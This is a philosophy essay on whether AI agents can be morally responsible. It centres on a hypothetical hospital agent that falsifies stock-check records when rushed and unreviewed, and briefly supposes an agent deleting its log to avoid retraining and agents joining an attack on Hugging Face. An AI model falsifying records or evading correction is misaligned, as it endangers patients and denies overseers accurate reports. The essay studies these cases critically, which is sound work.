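Addiction is a difficult case for Sripada's view too. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that the view makes people struggling to recover from addiction responsible for their relapses. A relapse could express a care if, for example, the person drinks to spend time with friends she loves.

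The hospital agent is like Huck in reverse, because it says that false entries are wrong and then makes them. Under Frankfurt's and Watson's theories, it might be excused if its statements reflect real endorsement or real values. But if Huck deserves credit for his kindness despite his principles, the agent's principles shouldn't automatically excuse its dishonesty.

Relying on what a model endorses would also have strange results. If a model's description of itself settled which dispositions were its own, the harmful answers of Weckauff's financial-advice model would count as its own because it called itself misaligned, but those of her insecure-code model would not, because it called itself well behaved. A developer could then excuse any model by training it to disapprove of what it does.

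On Sripada's theory, the answer depends on more than words. Suppose that 3 of the 30 dosing errors turned up in the 100 tasks with a deadline and no reviewer, about what an even spread would give. The agent's concern for patients would then be active in the same tasks where it falsifies records, which is some reason to call that concern its own. But a concern to finish on time could pass the same test, and a deep self can contain both concerns. It is also unclear whether a language model has anything like the feelings that are part of caring.

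### The belief in a good true self

People often assume that a person's true self is good. In a 2014 study, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people about Mark, a devout Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction was part of Mark's true self. Both groups read the same description, so their answers seem to depend partly on which side of Mark they approved of.

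This tendency might explain why many people think a bad upbringing reduces the blame for a cruel act but not the praise for a kind one. They may see the cruelty as hiding a good true self and the kindness as expressing it. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) treats this explanation with caution because people show the asymmetry in only some kinds of case. People may also hold back blame because harsh treatment usually follows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers question whether praise and blame require the same capacities. If the required capacities differ, the argument from Huck's credit to the agent's blame is weaker.

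The studies give a reason to distrust the quick judgment that a language model's helpful Assistant is the real agent and a harmful character is an intruder. People who assume that true selves are good would probably make that judgment whatever was going on inside the model.

### A character or a collection of traits?

The philosopher Seth Lazar suggests a more demanding standard in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). He holds that moral character requires enough understanding to tell right from wrong, and dispositions that fit this understanding closely enough for the agent to act on it. Both must also hold up in situations unlike those the agent was trained on. In replies to readers on the Cosmos Institute website, he distinguishes a persona, which is just the sum of an agent's dispositions and attitudes, from a good character, in which they form a complete and coherent set.

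Lazar and two colleagues tested whether models' stated preferences are coherent. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better option than the one before, and had models choose between each statement and 30 others. A coherent model should pick a statement more often the higher it is on its ladder. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent on this measure, compared with 10 percent for a model that had only been pretrained.

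The models were less coherent on subjects further from their alignment training. Lazar suspects that the trained character stays coherent near its training data, and that elsewhere the model falls back on the mix of characters it learned in pretraining. He hasn't tested this yet, and he warns that choices between statements may not match what models do in practice.

By Lazar's standard, the hospital agent doesn't have a good character, because when nobody is checking, it often fails to act on what it knows about honesty. It has a collection of traits, most of them good. This also undermines the excuse, since a false entry can't be a departure from a good character the agent never had. Many people would fail the standard too. Lazar says people are rarely coherent and depend on institutions and one another to keep them in line.

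The agent's honesty could still be real. In *Vices, Virtues, and Dispositions*, Azzano and Raimondi (2023) distinguish people who are indifferent or malevolent from people who have a genuine virtue that something keeps interfering with. Their example of interference is a man who knows how to drink in moderation but drinks too much at a new brewery because he wants to try all the beers. He still has the virtue of moderation, but he is to blame for drinking too much.

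The helpful character would more plausibly be the agent's own if it dealt with the agent's failures as well as avoiding them in easy conditions. The hospital could test this the next morning by giving the agent its log, which shows the missing checks, and asking it to plan the day's orders with no deadline. If the agent marked the 20 false entries as unchecked before anyone mentioned them, its honesty would extend to what it had done under pressure, and Hume might see this as the beginning of repentance. That would be a reason to blame the agent less from then on, but it wouldn't make the original entries any less dishonest.

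## Does it matter that other people gave the agent its dispositions?

The hospital agent didn't choose to be honest in ordinary tasks, or to falsify stock checks when it has a deadline and no reviewer. Both dispositions came from training that other people designed. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that a history like this stops a machine from being morally responsible, however sophisticated it is.

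### The argument from engineering

Many sceptics about machine responsibility pick an ability that machines lack, such as feeling, and roboticists reply that they can build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that robots could have all the usual abilities, including consciousness, emotions and reflection on their own values. Their argument is about where the robot's goals and values came from:

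1. A robot gets at least some of its goals and values from engineers. Even a robot that learns needs a goal to start with, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motive to do anything.
2. The robot can't shed these goals and values, which means getting rid of them or greatly weakening them.
3. If an agent can't shed a value and didn't arrange to have it, the agent holds that value by compulsion. Engineering values into an agent in this way amounts to manipulation.
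4. A manipulated agent doesn't govern itself, so it isn't responsible for actions rooted in those values.
5. Robots therefore aren't responsible for such actions.

Steps 3 and 4 draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that self-government depends on an agent's history. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day, while her colleague Beth has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly erase Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves the long days too and, on reflection, approves of her new values. Mele says that Ann governs herself but Beth doesn't.

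Unlike Beth, a robot has no earlier values for engineers to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore use another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place. Mele counts those values as compelled too.

People also owe their characters to genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of outside influence matters, not outside influence in itself. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he gives up nearly all of those values and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could even imagine a robot doing this.

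This answer is hard to combine with their claim that compulsion doesn't need an agent behind it. Babies don't choose to want comfort and company, hardly anyone could shed these desires later, and much of what people learn builds on them. If desires that people can't shed removed responsibility for everything built on them, no human would be responsible, because evolution gave everyone such desires. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that people can shed most of the values they build on these desires, as the soldier's son did. But then responsibility would depend on whether an agent can revise its values, not on who supplied the first ones.

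The argument also fits a language model less well than a robot with a fixed goal. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward in reinforcement learning as something the robot values. A developer uses rewards to change a language model during training, but the finished model need not value those rewards. It has the dispositions that training produced, and the developer may have intended only some of them.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) repeat the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* and add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either, even when they act together with people. Gudmunsen (2025) replies in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Much of this disagreement depends on how to judge people who have been shaped by someone else.

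### Plum, Ernie and Robert Harris

Philosophers have mostly used manipulation cases in an older dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Derk Pereboom argues against them with four versions of a story about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises them:

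- In Case 1, neuroscientists produce every state of Plum's mind, moment by moment, by remote control.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed Plum to weigh reasons selfishly when they created him, and they can't control him directly.
- In Case 3, Plum's home and community trained him to be equally selfish when he was too young to prevent it.
- In Case 4, Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world and is just as selfish.

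In every case Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that several leading compatibilists set, such as acting in character and responding to reasons in a stable way. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else if determinism is true. A trained AI agent is closest to Plum in Case 2, or in Case 3 if training is more like an upbringing.

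In Mele's zygote case, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and all its laws, so she can create a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into Ernie, a man whose act will bring it about. De Marco and Cyr (2024) note in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that many people will think Ernie isn't responsible for that act, although Diana did all her work before he was born.

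In 1978 Robert Harris murdered two sixteen-year-old boys in California so that he could use their car in a bank robbery, and soon afterwards ate what was left of their lunch. Gary Watson discusses him in a 1987 essay, *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*. People who hear only about the murders tend to feel outrage. They may also feel sympathy when they learn that Harris's father beat him, his mother rejected him and other inmates raped him in a youth prison. Some wonder what they would have become in his place. But the outrage doesn't simply go away, because his childhood explains how he became cruel without showing that he wasn't cruel.

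### What each reply saves

The hard-line reply is that manipulated people can be responsible. Harry Frankfurt holds that responsibility depends only on what goes on in a person's head around the time of the act, wherever the motives came from. McKenna is more cautious. He starts with Case 4, in which Plum can feel remorse, guilt and pride, and says an open-minded reader should be undecided whether this Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases don't differ in a way that matters, the reader should still be undecided about Case 1.

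McKenna is writing about basic desert, so his reply leaves open the possibility that a designed agent is responsible in even the strongest sense. But he makes Plum's responsibility plausible by emphasizing Plum's rich emotional life. The hospital agent may have no emotions, and a reader who starts with that case may not be undecided about whether the agent is responsible. At most, the hard-line reply shows that design is not a separate obstacle to responsibility for an agent that meets the other conditions.

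Defenders of the historical reply accept that some manipulated people aren't responsible and look for something in their past that sets them apart. Mele's Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, but not wholeheartedly, so he freely set out to become wholehearted about it. As an adult, he kills a man. Sally is one of the kindest people alive until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's while she sleeps, and the next day she kills a neighbour. Many people blame Chuck but not Sally. On "bypassing" views, the difference is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacity to assess and endorse values for herself. This reply preserves accountability and basic desert for Chuck and most ordinary people, but not for Sally. She could still be answerable, since she had reasons for the killing and could state them.

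On a bypassing view, whether an AI agent is excused may depend on when it acquired its bad disposition. The models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code were already finished assistants, so if they had any capacity to assess their values, their case is like Sally's. An agent that was dishonest from its original training is more like Ernie, who had no capacities for Diana to bypass. The view could therefore excuse an agent whose dishonesty came from later fine-tuning but not one that was equally dishonest from the start. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this awkward result by counting innate values as compelled.

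Altehenger and colleagues reply to Hakli and Mäkelä by separating kinds of responsibility. They point out that the main users of manipulation cases are asking who deserves harmful blame, and they take no stand on whether machines ever deserve such blame. Their own claim is about attributability. Travis, a taxi driver who runs a man over to save time, may be ruthless because of an unfortunate upbringing or because neuroscientists manipulated him. Either history might make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. It is fitting to disapprove of ruthlessness wherever it came from, even if he had no control over becoming or staying ruthless.

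This is the most secure of the three replies because its claim is the most modest, and it fits the mixed reaction many people have to Harris. The hospital's staff could accept it and still call the agent dishonest under pressure, without thinking that it deserves to suffer. The reply is less convincing for Plum in Case 1, because if the neuroscientists produce every one of his states, the selfishness seems to be theirs. A disposition probably has to persist without its makers' constant input before it reflects on the agent. If a user told the agent to falsify each entry, the false entries would show little about the agent except that it obeys.

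Another possibility is that manipulation reduces blame without removing it. De Marco and Cyr describe a proposal by Montminy and Tinney, who think Plum is less blameworthy in Case 1 because it is harder for him to do the right thing. He refrains in only a small proportion of the nearby possible situations where he could gain by killing someone. By this measure the hospital agent has a poor excuse, since it makes an honest entry in 80 of the 100 tasks with a deadline and no reviewer. An agent that falsified 95 of them would have a better excuse, which is odd, because its disposition is worse.

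The origin of a disposition may also affect who is entitled to blame the agent. Patrick Todd imagines that God created a deterministic world knowing that Ernie would kill someone in it, and finds it very counterintuitive that God could blame Ernie. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. King objects that this would make it equally wrong for anyone to blame Ernie, whereas it seems especially wrong for God to do so. If King is right, an injured patient may be entitled to blame an agent even if the developer that trained it is not.

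### Dispositions that nobody intended

Diana wants Ernie to act as he does, and the psychologists want Sally to kill. But the hospital agent's developer presumably wanted honest records and got false ones by accident, perhaps by rewarding the agent for finishing on time, so it isn't obvious that anyone manipulated the agent into falsifying records.

On some theories, an agent is less responsible, or not responsible at all, if someone else intentionally manipulated it. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* mentions the view that an agent is responsible in the basic desert sense only if nobody has intentionally manipulated it. De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) examines several theories of this type. On Robyn Repko Waller's theory, a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if someone else effectively intends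 her to do it and intervenes to bring it about, unless she intentionally got them to intend it.

Under Waller's theory, the hospital agent deserves less praise for its honest entries because the developer intended it to make them and trained it to do so. The theory gives no reason to reduce the agent's blame for the false entries, since nobody intended those.

Gideon Yaffe's theory supports the same conclusion. He compares a child whom a jailer keeps in a dark room to make him docile with a child who is confined in the same way through misfortune. If the first child began to rebel, the jailer would make him docile again, so fewer lives are open to him than to the unlucky child. A developer that tests an agent and retrains it when it lies is likewise keeping it honest, at least in situations that the tests cover. But if the agent's tendency to falsify had faded during training, nobody would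 have restored it.

De Marco and Cyr test such theories with manipulators who make mistakes. In one version, the psychologists want Sally to kill George, but she kills another neighbour instead. In another, they have the wrong address and operate on Sally instead of their intended target. In a third, the manipulators want their target to bake a neighbour a pie but accidentally produce a murderer. De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changed her in much the same way. De Marco and Cyr suspect that anyone who excuses the original Sally will also excuse her in the versions with mistakes, and that many people will excuse Natalie too.

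The pie case is the closest to the developer's accident. If its victim has an excuse, the excuse can't depend on anyone having intended the murder. Harris's case supports this, since people can feel sympathy for him without believing that his parents set out to raise a murderer. Philosophers disagree about whether the invented cases support this conclusion. Xiaofei Liu argues that changes caused by natural forces are a problem for bypassing views, while De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, argues that they give bypassing theorists no reason to change their minds. An accident in training probably shouldn't be called "manipulation", but the agent doesn't lose an excuse just because nobody intended the result.

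The source of a bad disposition matters less than what it did to the rest of the agent. In Mele's example, Carl has committed to not eating snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an urge to eat one. He can always resist, but he gives in about 5 percent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether the urges came from the manipulator or arose normally. Carl still has his commitment, whereas Sally had no competing values left that could have stopped her.

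An agent with mixed dispositions may be more like Carl than like Sally. The hospital agent falsifies 20 percent of its entries when the trigger is present, which is more often than Carl gives in but far from always. If honesty keeps it from falsifying the other 80 percent, then training gave it both a temptation and the means to resist, and the fact that the temptation came from training is a weak excuse. But if random choices during text generation determine which entries are false, the agent isn't resisting anything. And if its good character disappeared whenever the trigger was present, it would be like a version of Sally who changed back every evening.

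### Praise for the good and no blame for the bad

Susan Wolf's theory leads to nearly the opposite of Waller's result. In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), she argues that responsibility requires, roughly, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Suppose a woman returns a wallet she found, and she is so honest that she couldn't have kept it. She returned it for the right reasons, so she had the ability and deserves praise, even though her character determined what she did. A man whose upbringing left him unable to see any reason to return the wallet lacked the ability, so he doesn't deserve blame for keeping it.

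If the hospital agent's dispositions determine everything it does, then under Wolf's theory it seems to deserve credit for its honest entries but no blame for its false ones. But the credit depends on the agent's reasons. If it keeps honest records only because training penalised the false entries that someone caught, it deserves no praise for its honesty.

A reversed version of Chuck's case raises doubt about whether an agent deserves credit even when it acts for good reasons. Manipulators give Chuck Sally's kindness, and he then does charitable things once unthinkable for him. Nelkin and Whittle, who hold theories like Wolf's, think he deserves praise. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to disagree and to give Chuck no more credit than they give Sally blame. People who react this way should also hesitate to praise an artificial agent for honesty that its developer gave it.

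Wolf's excuse is harder to apply to an agent with both good and bad dispositions. The man who kept the wallet couldn't see the reason to return it, but the hospital agent seems to act on the reason for honest records most of the time. Whether it was able to act on that reason in the 20 tasks depends on what counts as an ability. A pianist with stage fright can play the piece, but not in front of an audience. If the trigger blocks the agent's ability in the same way, Wolf's theory excuses the false entries. If a warning that the patient was in danger would have made nearly all the entries honest, the agent could respond to a moral reason even under the trigger, and the false entries are much harder to excuse.

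A critic could insist that "able" means able in exactly those circumstances, with everything about the agent held fixed. On that reading, an agent whose dispositions determine its acts never deserves blame. But neither does any human wrongdoer in a deterministic world, so machines would have no special excuse.

### Keeping a bad disposition

An agent that could foresee its own bad behaviour and do something about it would be a counterexample to step 2 of Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. Mele defines a value as unsheddable only if the agent's psychology prevents it from voluntarily bringing about conditions that would let it shed the value. A heavy drinker who can't stop by willpower may still be able to check into a clinic. Similarly, an agent that can't rewrite its own weights may be able to tell the hospital what it does under a deadline and ask for retraining. It could also ask for a reviewer,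 which would at least keep the trigger from occurring.

Suppose the hospital shows the agent its log, explains that one in ten false entries harms a patient, and lets it send any order to a reviewer. The agent then accepts another 100 tasks with a deadline and no reviewer, and doesn't ask for a reviewer. On the earlier figures, it will make about 20 false entries and harm two patients. It wasn't under a deadline when it decided not to ask, so it can't claim that the trigger had disabled its honesty.

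Philosophers call responsibility derivative when it comes from responsibility for something earlier. The agent might be to blame for the false entries only because it failed to ask for a reviewer, much as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because he chose to drink. The agent's good dispositions then count against it, because they gave it a chance to prevent the harm. An agent that was dishonest in all conditions might never have had that chance.

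Derivative blame requires the agent to know about its disposition, and its own impression may be wrong. The models that Weckauff and colleagues trained on insecure code described themselves as well behaved, so the hospital would have to supply the evidence. The agent would also need a memory that lasted until the next set of tasks. Without the knowledge or any way to act on it, the agent still has its bad disposition but isn't choosing to keep it.

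Chuck kept his bad disposition and also worked to get rid of his reservations about it. An agent that deleted its log to avoid retraining would be doing something similar, and the fact that someone else gave it the disposition would excuse it less.

A sceptic could object that the agent's willingness to ask for help also came from its training. Galen Strawson and Saul Smilansky make a more general version of this objection. They hold that a person is responsible for an act only if she contributed something necessary to it and nothing independent of her was enough to bring about that contribution. McKenna replies that this condition merely expresses the intuition that determinism rules out responsibility, so it can't be used to argue for that conclusion. If the objection succeeds, it excuses the soldier's son as well as the agent, because his ability to question his father's values must also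 have come from somewhere.

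## Which thing would be responsible: the model, a running copy, a character or a group?

So far "the hospital agent" has meant a single thing that made 979 honest entries and 21 false ones. But a hospital could set up its software so that no single thing did both. It might start a fresh copy of the model for each task. Then 979 copies would each have made an honest entry, and 21 would each have made a false one. Or the software might switch to a faster, cheaper model whenever there is a deadline, and that model could make nearly all the false entries. Or training might have given one model both an honest character and a careless one, with deadlines bringing out the careless one.

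In the first arrangement, every copy still has mixed dispositions, even though none has a mixed record. A disposition concerns what something would do, and all 1,000 copies came from the same model, so each would falsify about one in five checks that had a deadline and no reviewer. In the other two arrangements, the good and bad dispositions may belong to different things, so there may be no agent with mixed dispositions to judge.

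### The stored model

A stored model consists of its weights and the design of the network that uses them. It can last for years and holds whatever dispositions training produced, good and bad, but it does nothing until somebody runs it.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of a language model system, if any, we should count as a mind. They report three objections by the philosopher David Chalmers to choosing the model: it is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between contexts for one set of beliefs and desires to explain.

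The second objection matters most for responsibility, because it means the stored model retains no trace of the false entry. The third is weaker in the hospital's case, because the agent's inconsistency follows a pattern. We still blame people who are honest only when someone is watching, even though they are inconsistent too.

The hardware is an even worse candidate. Different steps of one conversation can run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can process many conversations at once. The chip that produced a false entry for one patient might have been producing an honest one for another patient at the same time.

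### The running copy

In the blog post *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, timfduffy leans towards blaming the particular running copy that made the choice. Copies of a model share only a loose identity and usually remember little or nothing of one another's conversations. The post compares them to versions of one person in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps branching. It would seem wrong to blame someone for what another version of them did on a branch that split off long ago.

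But timfduffy thinks responsibility carries over between very similar branches. Two hospital copies with nearly the same instructions are very similar, so by this reasoning a copy that made an honest entry could share the blame for another copy's false one. Control is a better reason to blame the particular copy. The copy that wrote the false entry determined its content, and the others couldn't stop it.

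A running copy also has a record of what it has done during its task. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Beckmann and Butlin discuss, thinks this record isn't enough to make the copy a lasting subject, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of generating text to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward a large amount of internal information that isn't in the transcript. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st piece of text, it draws on the previous 100 through 64,000 separate channels. Some of this information works like an intention. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a pattern for the word "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". If the hospital agent decided to skip a stock check several steps before it wrote the false entry, the decision could persist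 in a similar way. That would be a reason to attribute the decision and the entry to the same thing.

The main problem with holding the running copy responsible is that it doesn't last. By the time a nurse finds that the drug is missing, the copy that made the entry has probably stopped running. But if the hospital has kept the complete transcript, the same model can reread it, which rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether this continues the original copy or creates a new one that repeats its history. In either case, the hospital could ask about the entry and get an answer based on much the same states.

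Chalmers himself prefers a bearer that can outlast a change of model. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents", virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. He calls their beliefs and desires "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which avoids assuming that they are real mental states. The thread continues if a different model takes over the conversation.

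Beckmann and Butlin think a conversation that passes from one model to another contains two minds, one after the other. The second model can't use the first one's internal states, so it has to build its own from the transcript. If it took over in the middle of Claude's rhyming line, it might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit".

If the hospital's software switched models in the middle of a task, Chalmers would count one agent with mixed dispositions, whereas Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds. Beckmann and Butlin's answer is more useful for assigning blame, because a model that takes over after a false entry had no part in the decision to make it. The thread is still useful for finding out what happened, because it contains the record.

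### The character

Characters, such as the Assistant that Marks and colleagues describe, have a fairly coherent set of values, which stored models may lack. Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways a character could be a mind. There could be a separate mind for each stretch of a conversation in which the character is active, or a single mind that is present wherever the same model produces that character.

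A model that switched between an honest character and a dishonest one would not be a single mixed agent. If anything was to blame for the false entries, it would be the dishonest character, and the honest one would have done nothing wrong.

The hospital agent is probably not like this. The evidence that Beckmann and Butlin collect supports only a few deep characters, mainly the helpful assistant, an "evil" character and perhaps one that claims to be conscious. They distinguish these from more superficial roles. For example, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. An agent that catches dosing errors in the same tasks where it falsifies stock checks looks more like one character with a serious fault than two characters that alternate.

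Whether a character persists also depends on the running copy. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to claim to be conscious, and edited the model's internal traces of its earlier replies without changing the transcript. When they asked the model ten times who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time and the edited version called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a character continues partly because the model draws on stored traces of its earlier replies as that character.

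If the same character in every copy is one mind, that mind acts in many places without remembering most of what it does. Beckmann and Butlin compare it to Chanda, an engineer in the television series *Pantheon*, whose captors run several uploaded copies of him at once and wipe their memories every day. Suppose one copy sabotages the code he is writing. The captors would have reason to distrust the others, who have the same temperament and values, but it would be unfair to punish them for sabotage they didn't commit.

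The hospital's copies can be treated similarly. One copy's false entry is evidence of a bad disposition that all the copies share, so it can reflect badly on all of them in the sense of attributability. Only the copy that made the entry could be accountable for it.

### Robin and Jennifer

Courts have had to decide whether one of a person's identities can be held responsible for what another did. People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, have two or more distinct identities that take control at different times, and serious gaps in memory. Some experts doubt that the disorder exists. Lawyers and psychiatrists call the main identity the host and the others alters.

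Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke, in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, describe three tests that American courts have used:

- Robin Grimsley drove drunk and said that an alter called Jennifer had been in control, without Robin's knowledge. In 1982 an Ohio court held her responsible because Jennifer was conscious and acting voluntarily.
- A woman named Denny-Shaffer took a newborn baby from a hospital and told an ex-boyfriend that it was theirs. In 1993 an appeals court ruled that the trial court should also have considered evidence that her host personality was unaware of the kidnapping.
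- In the *Rodrigues* case of 1984, a Hawaiian court required an examination of every personality, but it didn't explain what to do if some were innocent.

Suppose the hospital agent really did have an honest character and a dishonest one. The Ohio test would apply to the dishonest character, which was in control. The 1993 test would apply to the honest Assistant, which may not have been active at the time. The Hawaiian test would apply to both and could leave the case undecided. According to MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder*, an insanity defence based on multiple personalities rarely succeeds. But Kabene, Balkir Neftci and Papatzikis (2022), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder and the Law*, found no consensus in the legal system on whether patients with the disorder are responsible.

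The legal scholar Elyn Saks would excuse the defendant unless every alter took part in the crime or could have prevented it. She argues, among other things, that alters may be separate persons because they can reason, use language and be conscious of themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke reply that this is also true of an ordinary man on a particular day or in a particular mood, and nobody thinks he becomes a different person when the day or mood changes. They argue that two alters belong to one person if they share a brain and their chains of memories lead back to the same experience, such as a first day at day care. Jennifer's act can then be Robin's even if Robin doesn't remember it and couldn't have stopped it, just as what people did yesterday is still their act even if they have forgotten it and can't control it now.

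Matthews (2003), in *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID*, agrees that there is usually one person in these cases but rejects the test. Everyone already knows that the alters share a brain, which is why the cases are puzzling, so the test has to rely on the memories. Matthews argues that they aren't enough. He imagines surgeons dividing the brain of a boy called Gaz between two new bodies. Both resulting people remember Gaz's first day at school, but they are clearly two different people.

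Running copies are more like the two people who come from Gaz than like Robin and Jennifer. Suppose the hospital starts a copy at eight in the morning, gives it the day's instructions and then duplicates it. Both copies have a record of receiving those instructions. If one falsifies a stock check at noon, the history they share doesn't make the other blameworthy.

Two characters within one running copy are closer to Robin and Jennifer, but unlike Robin, who said she had no memory of what Jennifer did, a character that takes over during a conversation has access to everything the previous one did. Beckmann and Butlin count this against the idea that a change of character creates a new mind, because the new mind would start out connected to another mind's past. They mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his head. The usual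 view is that he was still the same person, although people said he was "no longer Gage". If the honest Assistant returns after a false entry and can see that the check is missing, it can at least report and correct the entry.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke also have a practical reason for treating alters as one person. A court can't lock up one without the others. This is less of a problem for characters. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers kept a model's internal activity near its usual assistant pattern, and the rival character's behaviour disappeared. A developer might be able to suppress the dishonest character while the honest one kept working.

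### A group of copies

Agents are harder to count when they work in groups. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies work with other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission, and nobody can work out which agent was responsible.

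Arbel and colleagues separate two questions about identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to the human behind it. "Thick" identity picks out an AI agent with stable goals of its own, which a penalty could influence. A penalty on the wrong agent won't deter the one that did the harm.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. Because it could lose money and computing power in a lawsuit, the AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. This could create a stable group for the law to penalise, but it wouldn't show that the group was morally responsible. Arbel and colleagues call their reasons for penalising AIs purely pragmatic.

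List and Pettit's work on group agency gives a reason to think that a group can sometimes be responsible in its own right, because a group that follows a procedure can reach a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three copies of a model are allowed to record a drug as in stock without checking the shelf only if three conditions are met. They decide by majority vote whether each condition is met, and the procedure applies the rule to the results. If each copy thinks a different condition fails, every condition still passes by two votes to one, so the group records the drug as in stock even though each copy thinks the rule forbids it.

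| | The patient needs the drug tonight | The shelf was full this morning | Nobody has taken any since | Should we skip the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, by the rule |

The group skips the check even though every copy thinks it shouldn't. If a patient is harmed, the decision was the group's and not any single copy's. The group would have a stronger claim to be an agent if it could notice this result and reconsider. Copies of one model may disagree less than people do, since they differ only in what they have read and in the randomness of generating text.

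Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that a suitably organised company can control its actions, have intentions and know that it is causing harm. He cites Peter French's view that a company's chart of roles and its decision policies make it a moral agent. But he doesn't extend this to machines because, like Hakli and Mäkelä, he treats their design as manipulation. He thinks companies avoid this problem because their members are people who can choose freely. A group made up only of copies has no such members, so on his account organising the copies wouldn't make them responsible. He allows an exception for machines whose design is abstract enough to leave them sufficient freedom.

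A group can also split, as it did when roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose twelve hospital copies vote seven to five to falsify a record, and all twelve then help. They have acted as one agent, and the five are like outvoted directors who carry out the board's decision. But if seven falsify the record and five refuse, the twelve have made no common decision. The seven might form a group agent if they have a way of making decisions together. Exchanging messages isn't enough, since rioters also talk to each other.

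The five that refused aren't to blame for the false record, but they may not have better dispositions than the other seven. If all twelve had the same instructions, the split could be due to chance, and the same five might join in next time. If the five had each read a warning about patient safety, they would still have the same underlying dispositions as the others, but their refusal would show that the model can respond to a moral reason.

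### After retraining

Changing one of a model's billions of weights surely shouldn't cancel the blame for a false entry, but if a model is defined by its exact weights, any retraining produces a new model. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke describe Joe, a heroin addict whose religious conversion changes his personality almost completely. He should still inherit what his grandfather left him, and he is still guilty of his earlier crimes, although a court might reduce his sentence. If a new personality removed guilt, a criminal could plan a crime and then escape punishment by changing.

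Joe still has the same body and probably remembers his crimes. The retrained hospital agent may have nearly the same weights, but it knows about the false entries only if someone shows it the log. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke think forgetting wouldn't settle the matter, because someone with complete amnesia is still the same person. Matthews replies that the person with amnesia did once form the memories. The hospital agent's stored model never formed any, because doing the task didn't change its weights. So the corrected model is more like someone reading about a crime for the first time than someone who has forgotten it.

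The developer can also run the corrected version in one hospital while the original works in another. The two can't be identical, since they are behaving differently side by side. But it would be strange if the corrected version's guilt depended on whether the second hospital had installed the update. This suggests that strict identity matters less than which dispositions and memories have survived.

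If retraining removed the tendency to falsify, there is little reason to blame the successor for entries that an earlier running copy made. It could still have the job of correcting them, much as a company that buys another may take on its debts without having done anything wrong. If the tendency survives in a hidden form, the successor can deserve disapproval for its current disposition, but it still didn't make the old entries.

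Penalising the successor might also fail to deter the original. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke point out that a person can fear a future punishment even if he knows his personality will have changed by then. An artificial agent would have a similar reason to behave well only if it cared what happened to its successor.

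## When are the makers to blame for what a bad disposition causes?

Whether the hospital agent is a model, a running copy or a character, people trained and released it. If a patient goes without a drug because of a false entry, the obvious people to blame are those who built an agent that makes false entries, even though they never told it to do so and could not have known that it would falsify that entry on that night.

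### The argument for a responsibility gap

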